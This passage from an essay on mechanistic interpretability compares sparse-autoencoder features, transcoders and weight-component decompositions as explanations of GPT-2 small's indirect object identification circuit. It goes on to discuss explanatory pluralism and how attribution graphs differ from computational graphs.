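| The model notices the repetition by the longer route | An induction head attends from the second "John" to "went" | A query component for names matches a key component for words that follow a name |
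| The model turns away from "John" | An S-inhibition head attends from "to" to the second "John" | A query component for prepositions matches a key component that responds more strongly to repeated names, and an output component suppresses certain names |
| The model picks "Mary" | A name mover head attends from "to" to "Mary" and copies the name | An output component favours women's names, and the head suppresses another that favours men's names |

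Removing the induction head's query and key components from the weights abolished the attention from the second "John" to "went". Removing the corresponding pair from the S-inhibition head greatly weakened its attention to the second "John". In one test of what some of the components respond to, a sequence of 60 random tokens was repeated, and the induction head's output component was among those that differed most between the two copies.

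### What matches and what is left over

The three explanations give the same route from the repeated "John" to the answer. Features also match each other in much the same way as weight components do. In the "WebM" example, a feature for the current token matches a feature for what came before. In the induction head for names, a query component for names matches a key component for words that follow a name.

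Some of the agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Cao and colleagues used the published circuit to choose which heads and tokens to examine. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) is a more independent check, because it uses sparse autoencoders to predict which heads are in the circuit. On its measure of how much the model favours the right name over the repeated one, the full model scored 3.55, the predicted circuit 3.62 and Wang and colleagues' circuit 4.11. Both circuits can do the task, but they aren't the same. Since both score above the full model, the heads they leave out seem on balance to reduce the model's preference for the right name.

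The largest mismatch concerns the name mover heads. Wang and colleagues showed that these heads copy particular names. When they applied a head's matrices to the activations for a name, that name was among the model's five most likely predictions more than 95% of the time for name mover heads and less than 20% of the time for the average head. Cao and colleagues found no component for "Mary" in the head they studied. The components they describe tell women's names from men's, which is enough to choose between Mary and John but not between Tom and John. Random names must often produce pairs of the same gender, so these components explain only part of what the matrix does. Cao and colleagues suggest that allowing more components might reveal narrower ones.

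A component can also extend over several heads. To decide which components belong to a head, Cao and colleagues considered only those with at least a quarter of their reading direction (by squared length) in that head's share of the matrix. A component that passes this test may still get most of its input from other heads.

Each explanation also omits something that affects the behaviour. Wang and colleagues didn't intervene on the MLP layers in their main experiments, yet the model couldn't do the task when they disabled every MLP after the first. Ge and colleagues include MLPs through transcoders, but they remove the autoencoders' errors from their graphs because nobody can interpret those errors, even though they help the model perform well. Cao and colleagues trace only attention components in this task, and their components don't have to add up to the weights.

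Backup heads are a different kind of remainder. Wang and colleagues discovered them by disabling other heads, which Ge and colleagues don't need to do to evaluate a circuit. Whether backup heads are parts of the mechanism depends on the phenomenon being explained, because they help the model do the task when other heads are disabled but contribute hardly anything to an ordinary answer.

The three groups also explain slightly different phenomena. Wang and colleagues explain average performance over many sentences, Ge and colleagues explain answers to two versions of one sentence, and Cao and colleagues explain one answer. The explanations are broadly compatible, but nobody could yet use them to match up all the parts.

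Some researchers avoid the problem by training networks whose weights are easier to interpret from the start. Cao and colleagues cite the weight-sparse transformers of Leo Gao and others as an example. If most weights are exactly zero, each unit has few connections. For example, a layer whose weights have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) doubles its first input and triples its second, so we can read what each unit depends on and how. In such a network, the parts in the activations and the parts in the weights could match almost trivially. But a network forced to keep most of its weights at zero may solve a task differently from an ordinary one, so the match wouldn't show that ordinary networks have the same parts.

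### One mechanism with two kinds of part

If activations and weights are both parts of a mechanism, the two lists would be compatible, because each would contain half of the mechanism. The explanations of indirect object identification fit this view, since Ge and colleagues need weights to connect their features, and Cao and colleagues need activations to tell when a component is active.

If this proposal is right, the two lists should fit together, and we could test that in GPT-2 small, which both groups studied. The output component for repeated names writes along some direction in layer 3. An autoencoder trained on the output of that attention layer should have a feature along that direction, or a few features that together account for it. Removing the component should weaken those features on other prompts too. Cao and colleagues' matching test is a weaker version of this check because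 it compares meanings, not directions. Their components scored above chance on it but well short of the maximum. The proposal is therefore plausible, but the particular features and components that researchers have found fit together only loosely.

### One run and all runs

Another suggestion is that activation features describe what a mechanism does on one run, while weights describe the same mechanism across all runs. This would explain why the active features change with the prompt but the weights don't.

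Transcoders make the suggestion look attractive because they provide both kinds of description. The weight connecting two features is the same on every run, and multiplying it by the first feature's strength gives that feature's contribution to the second on a particular run. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites cases in which researchers used a transcoder's weights to predict which tokens would activate a feature, and the predictions matched what they saw when they ran the model. An explanation of one run can therefore be an instance of a general explanation.

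But the general description still depends on the runs, because Ameisen and colleagues had to correct the weights using how often features occur together. *Circuit Insights* objects that the corrected connections can differ greatly from the original ones and depend on the text the researchers used. The corrected weights therefore describe what happens across the training data rather than what the original weights would do with any input.

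The distinction between one run and all runs also doesn't separate features from weight components, since each has a part that stays fixed and a part that varies with the input. Both kinds of decomposition can describe a single answer or a general ability. The distinction does help with indirect object identification, where the two orders of the names may involve two mechanisms if we are explaining single answers, but are two cases of one mechanism if we are explaining the general ability. A good explanation of the general ability should include both cases.

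### Mechanisms at different levels

The two decompositions might instead describe mechanisms at different levels, as a cell biologist and a chemist do when they study the same muscle. Williams and colleagues stress that when one mechanism is nested inside another, neither is more real.

Nesting one description inside the other works fairly well for attention heads and weight components. Wang and colleagues treat attending to the repeated name as a basic operation of an S-inhibition head. Cao and colleagues explain how the head does this by describing components that respond to prepositions and repeated names. The nesting is imperfect because some components extend over several heads.

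Appealing to levels works less well for features and weight components. Lower-level parts make up the higher-level part, as molecules make up a filament. The weight components that write a feature for repeated names produce that feature instead, as the reticulum produces a change in the calcium level. Producing a feature doesn't put them at a lower level than the feature, and people describe both in terms of numbers and arithmetic. So if one person explains an answer with features and another explains it with weight components, they can't avoid disagreeing by saying that they work at different levels.

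### Decompositions for different purposes

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They trace the idea to phrases such as "carving neural networks at their joints", which suggest that a network divides naturally in one way, whatever we want to know about it. They favor explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models that cut across one another and serve different aims. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, it is not necessarily a problem that larger autoencoders split features into narrower ones. Researchers consider this a fault because they assume that one set of features is the true one.

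Mueller and colleagues similarly conclude that the best choice of what to intervene on depends on the study. Researchers can change a whole layer, a group of neurons, an attention head or a direction in activation space. These differ in size, in whether everything must pass through them, and in whether they belong to the network or come from something researchers trained on top of it. Activation features may suit a researcher checking whether a model has recognised a threat, while weight components may suit one changing how it finishes emoticons.

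Bushnaq and colleagues, who are looking for ground-truth mechanisms, could reply that being useful for some purpose is not enough. Their lookup table would be useful to someone who wanted only to reproduce the network's answers on its training data, but it doesn't describe the mechanism.

A pluralist can accept this, because the lookup table fails the pluralist's own tests of prediction and intervention. If every good decomposition must predict what the network does on new inputs and after we change it, then the network limits which decompositions are good, and the two sides would disagree only about decompositions that pass these tests and still don't match. When the splits of W are equally simple, someone who believes in true parts can say that W is the smallest real part, and a pluralist can say that several ways of dividing it are legitimate.

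The pluralist's comparison with levels in biology doesn't justify every case of feature splitting, because a larger autoencoder that splits a broad feature into narrower ones may no longer contain the broad one. Bushnaq and colleagues see splitting as a sign that a replacement may have learned an internal structure different from the network's.

The researchers themselves make room for purposes when they decide how much detail to include. Components that the method marks as unimportant still contribute slightly to the output, so leaving them out makes the description shorter but slightly less faithful. The researchers think this is usually worth it. They also suggest a method that would describe a run at several levels of detail, from a few important components to all of them. So our purposes can reasonably determine which behaviour we explain and in how much detail. It doesn't follow that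 they determine which parts the network uses for that behaviour at that level of detail, and the pluralist's examples from biology don't show that they do.

### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

Graphs that look different may also be incomplete descriptions of the same computation. An attribution graph alone is not enough to calculate a network's output. Bushnaq and colleagues think a full explanation must be a computational graph that specifies the functions connecting the parts and is equivalent to the network's own graph.

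In the two-layer example, the first layer turns the input (2, 3) into (5, −1), and the −1 becomes zero. An attribution graph for this run shows that the first unit contributed 5 to each output and the second unit contributed nothing. For the input (3, 2), the first layer gives (5, 1), and the output is (6, 4). We can't get this output from the attribution graph, because it doesn't contain the second layer's weights for the second unit or the rule that turns negative numbers into zero. The computational graph contains both.

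Attribution graphs can also show the wrong sizes for contributions when researchers estimate them from gradients, as Bushnaq and colleagues did. An attention head turns scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. If two tokens have scores of 10 and 0, the first gets almost all the attention. Changing its score slightly hardly changes its share, so the gradient is close to zero, yet setting the score to 0 would reduce the share to one half. A graph based on gradients would make whatever produced that score look unimportant.

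It is therefore risky to infer two mechanisms from two different attribution graphs, or one mechanism from similar graphs. Activation methods are designed to find short descriptions of a network's activations, and parameter decomposition is designed to find short descriptions of the weights the network uses on each run. Neither approach yet gives a short description of the computation, which is what Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want. Mueller and colleagues set a similar goal for interpretability research, a complete causal graph that explains how a model will generalise.

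A better comparison would extend each decomposition into a computational graph and run both on new inputs, with and without changes to the network. Such a graph needs values that vary from run to run, fixed numbers that determine how one value affects the next, and the nonlinear operations between them. A graph of activation features would therefore also need the weights that connect the features, and a graph of weight components would need the values that the components read and write on each run. Preliminary results by Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that weight components may interact at the neurons of an MLP more simply than in the worst case.
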